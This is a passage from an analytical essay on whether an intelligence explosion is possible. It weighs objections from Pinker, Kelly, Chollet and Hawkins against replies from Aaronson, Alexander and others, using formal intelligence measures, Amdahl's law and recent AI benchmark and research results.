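Pinker set out the objection in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), part of which appeared in Popular Science as *We’re told to fear robots*. He argues that people who fear superintelligence picture intelligence as a potion. In their view, animals have a little of it, humans have more, a future machine will have more still, and enough of it solves any problem. Pinker instead describes intelligence as "a contraption of gadgets", meaning software modules that each hold or acquire knowledge about how to pursue certain goals in certain domains. People have modules for finding food, making friends and bringing up children. Computers have modules for recognising faces or simulating the climate. Because these problems require different knowledge, Pinker thinks it is nonsensical to ask when AI will "exceed human-level intelligence".

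He gave a more exact version in 2022, in an essay that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, published together with a reply. Pinker defined intelligence there as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment", and reasoned roughly as follows:

1. A strategy is intelligent only relative to a goal and an environment. The same basketball tactic is clever for a team that wants to win and stupid for a team that wants to lose, and it may work under professional rules but not under college rules.
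2. Intelligence does not supply its own goals, so something else has to build them in.
3. No physical system knows every law and fact of the world it lives in.
4. So there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and engineers will produce better and better gadgets but no superintelligence and no singularity.

The first three steps are hard to dispute, but the fourth does not follow from them, because different goals do not always need different machinery. Arithmetic is useful in bookkeeping, navigation and physics, and a system that learns quickly could pursue many goals with the same machinery. Experiments are needed to determine how wide a range of goals one mechanism can serve.

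In 2018, experimental results mostly supported Pinker's view. He called the AI systems of the time idiot savants because they could hardly do anything they had not been set up to do, and a slight change in the scoring rules would defeat a game-playing program. He was less convincing when he wrote that he knew of no projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do every kind of intellectual work. DeepMind and OpenAI already had that aim.

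Pinker held the same view eight years later. The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate in September 2026, and Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He repeated there that any intelligent system is a mechanism, good at some problems and not at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. In November he published a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which opens with an attack on *AI 2027*, a forecast Alexander co-wrote.

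### Why not extrapolate IQ?

Pinker also defends IQ tests, which makes his position look inconsistent. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single number, the general factor or *g*. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, a second exchange from July 2022, Aaronson relayed a question from the writer Sarah Constantin, who asked why *g* should not still make sense somewhat beyond the highest human score.

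Pinker answered that *g* measures differences among humans, within a narrow range. He compared it to the pentathlon, where better swimmers are on average also better fencers and shooters. This correlation does not explain how bodies work, and nobody extrapolates from it to a superathlete. He added that if superintelligence meant very high scores on the parts of an IQ test, it arrived in the 1970s, when a few lines of code could recall strings of digits far better than any person.

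This is right about *g*. Test scores may correlate in people because of something like the general health of the nervous system, which has no obvious counterpart in a computer. But Pinker also compared *g* to horsepower, which is a meaningful quantity even though it does not explain how a car moves. That comparison rather helps the other side, because engineers have greatly increased the horsepower of cars.

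The writer Richard Hanania suggested in correspondence with Pinker that long arguments in defence of *g* have primed people to see a single scale of intelligence that extends across species and to machines. That could explain why the idea comes easily to some people, but it doesn't establish whether the idea is true.

### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

Aaronson admitted he had no definition of general intelligence, so he gave the example of a program that simulates Einstein's brain neuron by neuron, but runs a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later, because ten years of Einstein's thinking would take it less than four days. If it were joined by equally fast simulations of John von Neumann, Srinivasa Ramanujan and Jane Austen, working with thousands of copies of themselves, they would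 soon dominate the world's intellectual life. Aaronson thought this was enough to call them superintelligent.

Pinker replied that nobody was building AI by copying Einstein. He also pointed out that Einstein was not a genius in every field. In the early 1950s, Einstein thought that only a world government could save mankind from destroying itself, and thinking faster would have led him to give such advice sooner without improving it.

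Pinker's other objection was that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. There are 2ⁿ candidate theories that take *n* binary digits to write down. Searching a thousand times faster adds only about ten digits to the length of theories that can all be checked in the same time, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Progress therefore depends on knowing which theories to check. It also depends on experiments, which can go only as fast as the physical processes they study.

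Aaronson called this a switcheroo. Einstein did not search blindly through all possible theories, and a simulation of Einstein would have the same talent for finding shortcuts. The thousandfold speed-up would be in addition to that talent.

Aaronson has the stronger argument, but Einstein's later career gives Pinker some support. Einstein spent much of his last thirty years looking for a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism, and failed. Another thousand years of work might have failed too. Aaronson's example does show that something worth calling superintelligence is possible, provided that a computer can simulate a brain and run the simulation fast. It does not follow that one such mind would design a better one, although in Chalmers's speed explosion fast designers only need to build faster computers to run on.

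In the July exchange Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's powers. Anyone can define "superpower" as flight, X-ray vision and enormous strength, and would recognise a person who had it, but no advanced physiology provides all three. Engineers have built machines that fly and machines that use X-rays, and each relies on its own technology. Aaronson pointed out that this was a new claim. Pinker had seemed to think the idea of superintelligence was incoherent, and now he seemed to think it was coherent but that superintelligence could not exist.

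Aaronson appealed to evolution to argue that greater-than-human intelligence could exist. The width of the birth canal, the need to move around and a limited energy supply all constrained the size of the human brain, and natural selection never favored skill at algebraic number theory. He argued that it would be a strange coincidence if such a brain were close to the best that physics allows.

Pinker then turned to practicality. Nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners are physically possible, but nobody makes them because they would be very difficult to build and of dubious benefit. Even driving, a fairly simple task with huge rewards for success, had taken years of engineering aimed at that one problem. Aaronson answered by imagining a nineteenth-century sceptic who is told of a future device that will play music, carry letters, keep a calendar and do difficult sums. The sceptic could reasonably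 ask what those functions have to do with each other and why one "superpower" would enable them all. The general-purpose computer is a good counterexample to Pinker because a single mechanism did turn out to provide all these unrelated abilities. It shows that varied abilities do not always need varied mechanisms, though it does not show that intelligence will also turn out to have a single mechanism.

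### Kelly and Chollet

The technology writer Kevin Kelly made a case similar to Pinker's in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay in The Technium. Kelly objected to charts that put a mouse, a chimpanzee, a village idiot and Einstein on a single rising line. He wrote that no scientific evidence supports a single ranking of animals as different as an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a blue whale. A squirrel can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which no human could do. Kelly concluded that the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless because minds differ along many dimensions.

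He also argued that every design involves trade-offs, so a general-purpose mind will always lose to specialised ones at their own tasks. He added that no physical quantity is infinite, so intelligence must have a limit, and he saw no evidence that humans are not already at that limit.

Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* argues that all this is unconvincing, and there are good reasons to agree. One mind can be ahead of another on every dimension that matters for some purpose, in which case it ranks higher for that purpose however many dimensions there are. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* argues that the trade-offs constraining evolved brains need not apply to machines. Data centres, unlike skulls, can be enlarged, and a general system can call on a specialised one, as a language model does when it uses a calculator. An intelligence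 explosion does not require infinite intelligence, only a limit well above the human level, which Aaronson's point about the birth canal gives us a reason to expect.

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, made a different argument in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He held that intelligence is situational, because a brain works only together with a particular body, environment and culture. A newborn human brain placed in an octopus at the bottom of the sea would probably not survive for long. Many people with extraordinary IQs achieve little of note, since their circumstances matter as much as their brains. Most of what people call human intelligence is also stored outside the brain, in language, books and tools. No individual has ever designed a mind better than their own, and Chollet saw no reason why an individual machine should, though he thought a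 civilisation could if anything could.

Chollet is surely right that a mind needs a suitable environment, but this matters less for AI than for a human brain in an octopus's body. Most of the stored culture he describes is now text and code, which developers use to train models, and AI research happens largely on computers. His argument about individuals is stronger, since Good compared the machine with only one person at a time. The usual reply is that software can be copied. Aaronson's thousands of fast Einsteins would be closer to a civilisation than to an individual.

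### General factors in animals and machines

Alexander replied to Pinker's letter before the end of September 2026. His main point is simple. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some stage the series will pass the human level. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no good argument for expecting it to level off just below human ability. (Nor, one might add, is there a good argument for expecting it to level off far above.)

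Alexander supported this with "On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines", a 2017 joke paper by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, which argues that no machine could be larger than a human because size is not a single quantity. Some people are tall and thin, while others are short and fat. Yet a cruise ship is bigger than a person. The word "bigger" is vague in close cases but clear in extreme ones, and Alexander thinks "more intelligent" works the same way.

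The parody refutes Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. It is less effective against Pinker, who by July 2022 had stopped saying that nobody could recognise a superintelligence and was saying instead that nobody would ever meet one. The analogy with ships is persuasive because people have already built ships, but nobody has yet built a superintelligence.

Alexander's evidence that abilities correlate outside the human species is more useful. Researchers have found something like *g* in rats, primates and birds, and also in comparisons between species. Alexander suggests that it may reflect little more than the number of neurons. The evidence answers part of Kelly's challenge, because a general factor means that species that do well on one task tend to do well on others. This allows for exceptions such as the squirrel's memory but still ranks chimpanzees above mice.

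For AI, Alexander cites work by Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto. By his account, it shows that a single factor explains about 80% of the variance in models' benchmark scores, on tests from grammar and trivia to software engineering, so one number for each model would account for most of the differences between models. The other 20% reflects particular strengths and weaknesses. The research group Epoch AI publishes a similar index, and Alexander finds that it closely matches people's impressions of how capable the models are.

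The 80% figure does not show that AI systems contain a single mechanism called intelligence. Translation and arithmetic could use completely separate parts of a model and still both improve with more training. Across ten models, the largest trained with a thousand times as much compute as the smallest, scores in both skills would then rise together, and a statistician would find one strong factor. Pinker's contraption of gadgets could therefore produce this result.

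Still, such a result would undermine the conclusion Pinker draws from the gadgets. If more compute and data improve nearly all of them at once, developers don't need to know how each one works to improve the whole set. The New Savanna blog post *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022) took Pinker's side, complaining that people had little idea how an intellectual superpower would work beyond adding compute. Adding compute has since achieved a great deal. The political scientist Yascha Mounk observes in *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us* that the researchers who wanted to understand intelligence before programming it lost to those who trained neural networks and waited to see what emerged.

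### Legg and Hutter's scale

Pinker wrote in 2022 that no logician had ever set out a model of what general intelligence would consist of. The computer scientists Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter had done so in 2007. They first collected some 70 definitions of intelligence and boiled them down to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This is very close to Pinker's own definition. The difference is that Pinker counts a separate intelligence for each environment, while Legg and Hutter add up the results:

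Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose rewards total at most 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ, so simpler environments have a smaller K. The score Υ adds up the agent's expected rewards across all these environments, giving simpler ones more weight.

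For example, an environment with a two-digit program has a weight of 1/4, and one with a five-digit program has a weight of 1/32. An agent that earns 0.8 in the first environment and nothing in the second gets a total of 0.2. An agent that earns nothing in the first and 0.8 in the second gets only 0.025.

The weights also deal with an objection that Chollet took from the "no free lunch" theorems, which state that no method of solving problems beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. For example, if the task is to guess the next digit of 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, half of all possible sequences that begin like this continue with 0 and half with 1, so no way of guessing is better than any other. But the sequence that keeps alternating can be generated by a very short program. If simple patterns are more common than complicated ones, as they seem to be in the real world, a guesser who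 says 0 will do better.

Legg and Hutter's formula answers the charge of incoherence by showing that "more intelligent" can have an exact meaning for any two agents, whatever their bodies or mechanisms. But nobody can compute the score exactly, because no program can work out K(μ) for every environment. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure K, and in 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that this choice can drastically change the ranking of agents. The scale has a maximum, since neither the rewards nor the weights can add up to more than 1, and the formula doesn't show how close humans are to it. Defining the scale also doesn't show that any engineering method will raise a machine's score.

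Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* also objects to the word "quantity", because a quantity needs equal steps. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a clever high-school student, then extrapolated the trend. But nobody has shown that school years represent equal amounts of anything, so the trend may have no meaning.

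That is a fair criticism of the chart, but an intelligence explosion does not depend on it. It requires each generation of AI to be better than the last at AI research, and to arrive sooner. To tell which of two systems is better, researchers only need to rank them, which they can do by giving both the same projects. Dates are enough to show whether each generation came sooner. Researchers would need a finer measure to say how large each improvement is and how far the process might go. This could be the difficulty of the research problems that a system can solve.

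### Forecasts and test scores

Pinker's theory has implications for what AI systems can do, and he has made some forecasts. In 2022 Alexander predicted that each larger GPT model would stop making the mistakes of the one before. The psychologist Gary Marcus had found that early models failed questions such as how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then adds another. When asked whether Alexander was right, Pinker wrote, "Perhaps, though I doubt it". He argued that huge amounts of training data could at best make up for the lack of a world model, an internal picture of how things work. Later models answered such questions easily.

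According to Alexander, Pinker had already doubted in 2019, around the time of GPT-2, that AI would get much more intelligent. In 2023 Pinker noted that models at the time could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that AI would improve exponentially. Alexander treats all three statements as the same failed forecast. This is a little unfair, because the last one is about how fast AI will improve, not whether it will.

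Pinker wrote in 2022 that large networks had refuted his intuitions about what they could do, and in September 2026 he acknowledged underestimating how capable language models would become, as the Chinese technology site ITHome reported. He can still say that his theory survives, because he had written that even if new models avoided the old blunders, that would not show they were approaching general intelligence, "whatever that is". But his doubts came from the theory, since a text extrapolator without a world model should have kept failing at common sense. A theory that leads to a wrong forecast deserves somewhat less confidence, even if it does not strictly imply the forecast.

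A fairer test would use problems unlike any a system has seen. Chollet designed one in 2019, the first in a series now called ARC-AGI. He thought a benchmark should measure how efficiently a system learns a new skill, not how much skill it already has. In the first two versions, the system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The third version is a set of small game-like environments without instructions, so the system must discover the goal as well as the rules. Chollet and colleagues reported an early result in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), and the ARC Prize Foundation gave the starting scores for the third version in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The November scores are from two posts by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

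| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best models available | Under 1% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | November 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% |
| ARC-AGI-3, setup adapted to OpenAI's models | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |

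These results are hard to reconcile with Pinker's description of AI systems as idiot savants, since the same models also write software, translate and prove theorems. But the table also partly supports him. In March 2026, models that could already write working programs scored almost nothing on environments that humans could solve completely. GPT-6.2 Astra also gained about 30 percentage points from a change of setup, so the score does not measure the model alone. And once each version was public, developers knew what kind of puzzle to expect.

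A high score may also mean something different for a machine than for a person. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, the guest on Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), argues that AI does not think or reason as humans do and that researchers need better ways to measure it. An examiner can usually infer a person's other abilities from a good result on a reasoning test, because those abilities go together in people, but the same inference needs checking each time for AI.

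### Uneven ability and the feedback loop

AI ability remains very uneven. In *AI #196*, a November 2026 issue of his newsletter, Mowshowitz reports that Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis and that AIs are still remarkably bad at writing. This is probably because a computer can check a proof or run a program, which gives developers millions of reliable training signals, but nobody has an automatic test for a good essay.

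Alexander answers that if AI keeps improving, it will eventually surpass humans even at the things it is relatively bad at. This holds if its weak skills keep improving along with its strong ones, as they did on ARC-AGI-3 within eight months. Skills that nobody knows how to score may improve more slowly or stop improving.

An intelligence explosion could start even if intelligence takes many forms. Pinker defines intelligence in terms of achieving goals in an environment, and AI research is such a goal, so a system can be more or less intelligent at it. He expects better and better gadgets, and one of them might build AI. The variety of intelligence does not explain why that gadget could not build a better version of itself, so Pinker would need a separate reason. Kelly's essay even includes in its list of possible minds a mind that can create a greater one, which can then create one greater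 still.

Weakness at part of the research would hold such a system back, though weakness at poetry or babysitting would not. Suppose AI does nine-tenths of the work instantly, while people do the remaining tenth at their old pace. Research then goes ten times faster, and no improvement in the nine-tenths can speed it up further. The remaining tenth might well be research taste, the judgement about which ideas are worth trying. Mowshowitz, in *AI #189*, reports that OpenAI's AI solved 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, and that AIs are good at the kind of research taste people can measure. It is much harder to say how good they are at the kind people cannot measure.

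Pinker's objection has more force against the claim that the process would end in superintelligence. A series of AI systems, each better at AI research than the last, would produce one far better than people at nearly all intellectual work only if their other abilities improved too. So far those abilities mostly have improved together, if Alexander's 80% figure is right, but developers were trying to make those models good at many things. A system that chose its successors for their skill at AI research might produce much narrower ones.

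## Hawkins on how fast a machine can learn about the world

Jeff Hawkins expects machines to become more intelligent than people, but denies that this could happen suddenly. A machine needs knowledge as well as a good design, and he thinks most knowledge comes only from interacting with the world, which cannot be hurried. Unlike Pinker, who doubts that intelligence is one thing, Hawkins has a theory of what it is, and he uses that theory to derive a limit on how fast a machine can learn.

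### Thousands of small models

The neocortex, the wrinkled outer sheet of the mammalian brain, makes up about 70% of the human brain's volume. Hawkins credits it with everything people call intelligence, from sight to mathematics, while older parts of the brain supply motives such as hunger and fear. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle noticed that the neocortex's circuitry looks much the same everywhere, whether a region handles vision, touch or language. He proposed that evolution had enlarged it by copying a single unit, the cortical column. A human has about 150,000 columns, each roughly the size of a grain of rice.

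Hawkins argues in *A Thousand Brains* (2021) that intelligence comes from thousands of small models of the world, which columns in the brain's cortex learn through movement and sensation. In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 281*), he compares the view from one column to looking at the world through a straw. A column connected to a fingertip receives input from only a small patch of a coffee cup at a time. As the finger moves, the column combines what the finger feels with the finger's position to learn the shape of the whole cup. It tracks position with a *reference frame*, which works like the grid lines on a map. Many columns model the same cup at once, and the brain recognises the cup when they agree.

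In blind people, the visual regions of the neocortex often process touch or hearing instead. This is part of the evidence for the theory, since one would expect it if all the columns ran the same learning procedure. The theory is still disputed. The interviewer, Jim Rutt, suggested that most neuroscientists would accept a common circuit only in a weaker form than Hawkins does. Crows solve hard problems without a neocortex, so intelligence doesn't require one.

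If Hawkins is right, intelligence is the ability to learn a model of the world, and the columns are only the equipment for learning it. A machine with a perfect artificial neocortex would start with almost no knowledge. Its designers could add more columns, but those would contain no knowledge either. Hawkins says there is no knob to "up the knowledge" of a machine.

### Thinking a million times faster

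Neurons take at least five milliseconds to do anything useful, and transistors can work almost a million times faster. Hawkins therefore accepts that a silicon neocortex might think a million times faster than a person. At that speed, fifty years of thought would take 26 minutes.

He then argues that artificial neuroscientists of this kind could not have made decades of progress on the brain in less than an hour, because someone has to train the laboratory rats, and rats learn at their own speed. Hawkins's group are theorists who mostly read, argue and write software, but their theory depended on results from hundreds of experimental laboratories. Cosmologists would have to wait for telescopes, because no brain could have found out how common planets are around other stars just by thinking about it.

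Practical skills have the same problem. A pilot learns to fly a helicopter by making small movements and feeling what they do. Running a chip factory takes years of practice, because a book on chip manufacturing does not teach the subtle ways the process goes wrong. Even robots that already knew how to build a habitat on Mars could not build it a million times faster than people, since heavy materials bend or break if they move too quickly. Hawkins guesses that the robots might work several times faster.

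Hawkins also argues that making a brain larger does not help much by itself. The main visual region of the neocortex is twice as large in some people as in others. People with the larger region can see smaller things, but neither group notices a difference. Adding regions with more complex connections might help more, as it seems to have done in the evolution from monkeys to humans. Hawkins thinks machines could come to understand the world more deeply than people do.

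Hawkins concludes from this that there cannot be an explosion in which machines suddenly know much more than people. But his examples only show that knowledge will not grow a million times faster. If it grew ten times faster, science would make a century of progress every decade, and Hawkins gives no reason that this could not happen in many fields.

He also argues that superhuman intelligence is impossible, because no machine could beat every human at everything. It would have to fly every aeroplane, speak every language and know the architecture of every city. New knowledge would also keep appearing, and if scientists discovered a new means of communication by experiment, they would know about it before any machine did. This is true, but it sets the standard for superintelligence too high. A system could far exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual work without knowing every city.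 Hawkins makes an exception for the case where machines have replaced all the scientists, which is close to what believers in an intelligence explosion expect.

### The 2008 version

Hawkins gave a different argument in his 2008 answer to IEEE Spectrum. He imagined a computer that could design computers faster than itself. He said it might speed up progress for a while, but there are limits to how big and fast computers can get. He thought people would have reached the same point anyway, and the machines would get there only "a bit faster". He added, in *The Singularity*, that exponential growth uses up matter, energy and time at an exponential rate, and that these always run out.

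The argument does not establish how much faster "a bit" is. Suppose people alone would take 200 years to build the best possible computer, and self-improving machines would take ten. Both would reach the same limit, but anyone alive at the time would probably call the second case an explosion. The height of the limit also matters, and Hawkins's later book suggests that it is high. He writes there that artificial brains have no obvious limit on their size, and he discusses one with a thousand times as many columns as a human brain.

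The 2021 argument is better because it would still apply if computers could grow forever. A computer of any size would have to wait for experiments on rats to finish.

### Pinker on observation and experiment

Pinker makes a similar claim without relying on any theory of the brain. He wrote in his letter to Alexander that every intelligent system is limited by knowledge "attainable only by observation and experimentation". He had already argued in *Enlightenment Now* that reading the whole internet would not make a machine omniscient, because even a huge amount of data is finite.

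This is right about where evidence comes from, but it leaves open how much a good reasoner can learn from each observation. Johannes Kepler worked out the shape of Mars's orbit from Tycho Brahe's existing records. Other astronomers could have used the same records but did not find the ellipse. A machine that reasoned better than people might likewise learn a good deal from data that scientists have already collected. Alexander observes that the best AI models for translation are also among the best at forecasting political events, where forecasters cannot run experiments.

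When two theories fit all the existing data equally well, better reasoning no longer helps, and someone has to make a new observation that distinguishes them. Hawkins gives the example of theories of space and time. A fast machine might produce many of them, but people could test them only by building new telescopes and particle detectors.

### What a fixed delay costs

Such delays limit how much time faster thinking can save. If a project takes 80 weeks of thinking and 20 weeks of experiments that cannot be hurried, it will still take at least 20 weeks, however fast the thinking becomes.

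| Speed of thinking | Time spent thinking | Time spent on experiments | Whole project is faster by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 80 weeks | 20 weeks | 1× |
| 10 times faster | 8 weeks | 20 weeks | 3.6× |
| 100 times faster | 0.8 weeks | 20 weeks | 4.8× |
| A million times faster | 48 seconds | 20 weeks | 5.0× |

In general, if experiments take up a share *f* of the time and thinking becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes

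1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*) / *s*)

times faster. As *s* grows without limit, this approaches 1/*f*, which is 5 when *f* is 20%. Computer designers know the formula as Amdahl's law. If experiments take half the time, infinitely fast thinking can only double the speed. If they take 1%, it can multiply the speed by a hundred. So Hawkins's objection is very strong for some fields and weak for others.

The 20 weeks may not be fixed, either. They might consist of four five-week experiments that the laboratory has always run one after another. If none of the four depends on the results of the others, a laboratory with enough equipment could run them all at once in five weeks. Faster thinking could then speed up the whole project by at most 20 times, instead of 5. A better scientist might also see in advance that only one of the four was worth running, which would save the same time without extra equipment.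 But if each result determines what to try next, the experiments will still take 20 weeks.

A fixed delay for experiments also limits how an intelligence explosion could unfold. Suppose every new generation of AI needs a test that takes five weeks, however clever the testers are. Generations can then never arrive more often than every five weeks. Once they arrive that often, the process is no longer an intelligence explosion in the strict sense, because each generation takes as long as the last. Progress could still be extremely fast, since ten generations fit into a year. If each were twice as able as the one before, ability would rise about a thousandfold in that time.

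### Copies that share what they learn

Hawkins himself points out the main way around slow learning, which is to clone machines that have already learned. His Mars robots might spend years at a kind of school, learning about materials and tools. Once one robot had learned enough, engineers could copy its learned connections into a dozen others, and the next day give them all a new set of skills. People can't copy their learning this way, so every engineer who runs a chip factory has to go through years of practice that only one machine would need.

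Copies can also learn at the same time. If a thousand robots each practise for a day and pool the results, they have nearly three years of practice in total. Developers already train neural networks in much the same way, by running many copies on different data and combining the adjustments. The robots would not learn as much as one robot practising for three years, because many would make the same beginner's mistakes on the first day. They would also need a thousand bodies. Learning in parallel also doesn't shorten the wait for the first results, which take as long to arrive with a thousand rats learning a maze as with one.

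### Simulators and books

Hawkins accepts that a simulator can replace some of the practice needed to fly a helicopter, and replies that practising on a simulator would still take time. That is true, but the time would depend on the computer's speed rather than the helicopter's, which makes the pace of experience in a virtual world an engineering problem. The blog post *atb and the minecraft problem*, which agrees with him that an intelligence explosion won't happen, considers training a brain-like program inside the building game Minecraft. Its main objection is that Minecraft runs too slowly, because the program's education would take years unless its world could run dozens or hundreds of times faster.

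Simulators are seriously limited because they contain only what their makers already know. A simulator could teach a machine to fly, but it could not have revealed how common planets are around other stars. A simulated chip factory would break down only in ways its programmers had thought of, and Hawkins's expert is valuable for knowing the other ways.

Machines can also learn from other people's experience by reading about it, which is hard to reconcile with Hawkins's view that learning depends on a sensor that moves. He wrote in his book that "Nothing we call AI today is intelligent" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews, 2020). After ChatGPT appeared, he called ChatGPT a more limited form of AI and predicted that truly intelligent machines would work much as the brain does, in a company interview quoted in the forum thread *Seeking a Jeff Hawkins quote*. On the podcast Life With Machines, he describes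 deep learning as pattern matching, though he expects AI to surpass human intelligence eventually.

Hawkins may be right that language models lack something important. But they learned a lot of chemistry, law and programming without touching anything, because people had already explored the world and written down what they found. A machine that starts from the written record doesn't have to repeat centuries of observation. It still lacks any knowledge that was never written down, including the results of experiments that haven't been done.

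Since 2024, a non-profit organisation called the Thousand Brains Project has been developing Hawkins's ideas. Its engineers have written an open-source version of the cortical column, called a learning module, which can take input from a camera, a touch sensor or a laser scanner. In the project's *2025/12* (2025), a short talk on plans for 2026, Hawkins reviewed the principles behind the work, which include learning through movement, learning continuously, and needing very little training data. The last principle is in tension with his objection, because a machine that could learn a new object from a few touches would still need contact with the world, but much less of it. If the project succeeds, the need to learn about the world will slow progress less than it does now.

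### Which knowledge the loop needs

Hawkins makes an exception for mathematics. Mathematicians mostly think, write and share ideas, so he accepts that machines might work on some mathematical problems a million times faster than people. A program that explores the web could also learn very quickly, because it moves around by following links. The AI proofs of 2026 fit the mathematics exception well, because no one had to wait for an experiment or observation to find out whether they were correct.

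Software is similar, since a programmer can often test an idea in seconds. This matters because Good's feedback loop depends on learning how to build better AI, and researchers learn that mostly from experiments on computers. Those experiments can be slow too. Hawkins notes that his own group's simulations took days to run, and large training runs depend on scarce computing power. But faster computers and better programs can shorten these delays, unlike the time it takes an animal to grow or a planet to complete an orbit.

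The loop could therefore run for some time inside a data centre and produce a machine that learned much better than people but did not yet know much about the physical world. Hawkins is probably right that such a machine would not at first know how to run a chip factory. But it might need far less practice than a person, and it could pass the skill on to every copy of itself.

### Hurricanes and enzymes

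Weather forecasting is a good test of how much a machine can learn from old observations. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. Agence France-Presse reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) that Google DeepMind's three-day forecasts are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day ones. The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry found in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026) that, in the season up to 6 September, DeepMind's model had beaten the center's official forecasts of storms' paths by as much as 30% at five days ahead. It only matched the official forecasts of storms' strength.

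The model learned from records of past weather instead of waiting for decades of new storms, which counts against the idea that better knowledge always requires new observation. But testing it still involves the kind of delay Hawkins has in mind. A five-day forecast takes five days to check, and the Atlantic has one hurricane season a year, however fast the computer is. The gain of about one day's warning is valuable, but it is the sort of improvement one would expect from a good new instrument, far from a millionfold leap.

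A biological search in September 2026 gave a more disputed result. Anthropic said that about 950 copies of its Claude model, working as agents, had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted for editing genes. That is about 20,000 hours of work, or roughly ten years of full-time work for one person if an agent does as much in an hour as a human does.

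In CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had said that Claude was not trained on users' transcripts and that the company's biology team could not see them, according to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, September 2026).

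If Mestre is right, the episode is weaker evidence about whether AI can make discoveries on its own. It would still show copies searching in parallel through data that laboratories had spent years collecting. In early October, nobody yet knew what the enzymes did. A database search can find a promising sequence overnight, but finding out what it does in a living cell usually takes laboratory work. The case therefore supports Hawkins about as much as it supports his opponents.

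### From ability to use

Even after a machine has learned to do something, people may take a long time to put it to use. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the building of useful products, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. Factories gained little from electric motors for nearly forty years because owners first had to redesign their buildings and ways of working to suit the motors.

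Narayanan and Kapoor share part of Hawkins's argument. They think the world outside the laboratory limits how fast AI products can improve, because developers learn what goes wrong only by using a system in real conditions. A company has to make a self-driving car fairly safe before it can test it on public roads, and only those tests provide the experience that makes the car safer. Their example from medicine is a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

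In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tried to measure how well AI agents do real work. They gave the agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often evaluators judged the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent managed 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported scores on the same index of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both its earlier Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

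A rise from one project in forty to two in five within about thirteen months is hard to reconcile with the view that practical skill must come slowly. The agents improved this much without long training in each trade. But the best system still failed on most of the projects, and all of them were jobs that a person could do remotely on a computer, so the index doesn't cover work with helicopters or in chip factories. It also measures whether AI can do a job, not whether clients hire it, so Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about slow adoption even if the score reached 100%.

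Slow adoption would affect the feedback loop less than the rest of the economy. AI companies are among the first users of their own systems, and they can use a new model to help build the next one before hospitals or factories have reorganised. But they still have to wait for other people to make the chips and build the power stations.

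## Lanier and Holland on whether software improves by itself

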